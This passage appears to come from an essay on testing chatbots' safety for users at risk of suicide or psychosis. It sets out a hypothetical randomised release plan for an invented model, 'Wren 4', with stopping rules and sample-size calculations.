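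Blocking people at risk would make a chatbot's users more like trial participants, but it would repeat the trials' mistake of counting only the harm that happens inside the system. Students have credited a companion app with halting their suicidal thoughts, and even if some were wrong about the cause, nobody has shown that cutting them off would be safer. A blocked user might also switch to a worse product, such as one of the companion apps that did badly in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

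In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it may revoke access for people who plan violence, but guides those at risk of self-harm towards support. That distinction seems right. A chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide methods, or stop a role-play that feeds a delusion, and keep talking. A pause might help someone who has been awake for three nights in a manic state. If experts disagree about that, researchers could compare pausing the conversation with continuing it with more limits.

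### A worked plan for an invented release

Suppose a company wants to replace Wren 3, a general-purpose chatbot with 20 million weekly users, with Wren 4. The rates below are assumptions chosen to show the calculation.

| When | Step | What would halt or change the release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before | Simulated users talk to both models | Wren 4 does clearly worse with any high-risk group |
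| 6 weeks before | The company invites users to link their logs to health records and answer questions about suicidal thoughts and past psychosis | Too few people at risk agree |
| Release day | A computer gives half of the linked users Wren 4 and keeps the others on Wren 3 for 12 weeks | The independent board finds more serious harm with Wren 4 |
| From release day | Consenting users who show suicidal intent get one of two acceptable crisis responses | One response proves clearly worse |
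| Week 12 | Everyone moves to Wren 4 unless the board objects | The board asks for more time |
| Once the records are complete | The board publishes the results and the company revises the label | A subgroup has come to more harm |

If 3% of users agree to linkage, the study has 600,000 people, 300,000 on each model. If 0.1% of those on Wren 3 receive treatment for self-harm within 12 weeks, that is 300 cases. The study could reliably detect a 24% increase on Wren 4, to about 372 cases. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial found an increase of about that size.

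The board would first formally compare the two models when 300 cases had arrived in total. If 175 were on Wren 4 and 125 on Wren 3, everyone would return to Wren 3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about one in 200 studies. Hospital records can take months to arrive, so the board would also need to review reported deaths and emergencies as they came in.

People at high risk could still be harmed without much change in the average. Suppose 5% of participants, or 15,000 on each model, reported suicidal thoughts before the release. If 1% of them would receive treatment for self-harm on Wren 3, the study could detect a rise to about 1.35% on the other model. The questionnaire must not affect anyone's access to Wren. It would have to show sources of help to people who report suicidal thoughts and state plainly whether a person will read their answers.

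The crisis-response experiment would take longer. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 30,000 of Wren's users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and 900 of them would have consented. If 10% of people reached a human helper within a day under one response and 12% did under the other, the study would need about 7,700 participants to detect the difference, which would take nearly nine weeks of recruitment. Detecting the fall in self-harm described earlier, from 2% to 1.6%, would take at least nine months, and longer if the same people returned each week. The company would have to keep both responses unchanged throughout, even if it updated the model.

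A supervised trial with staged admission would run alongside the two experiments, because neither can compare using Wren with using no chatbot. Its first stages would probably finish after the company had moved on to Wren 5, so the team should record which model each participant used and keep enrolling people as the models change. A 12-week wait would slow the company relative to its competitors, but halving the wait would roughly halve the number of cases and make a dangerous update harder to detect.

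On release day, the label would state that nobody has measured Wren 4's effects on people with current suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Figures from the study could later replace that statement. If 3,000 participants had a history of psychosis and 5% of those on each model entered a psychiatric hospital within 12 weeks, the label could report that the rates were the same but that an increase of up to 1.6 percentage points was still possible.
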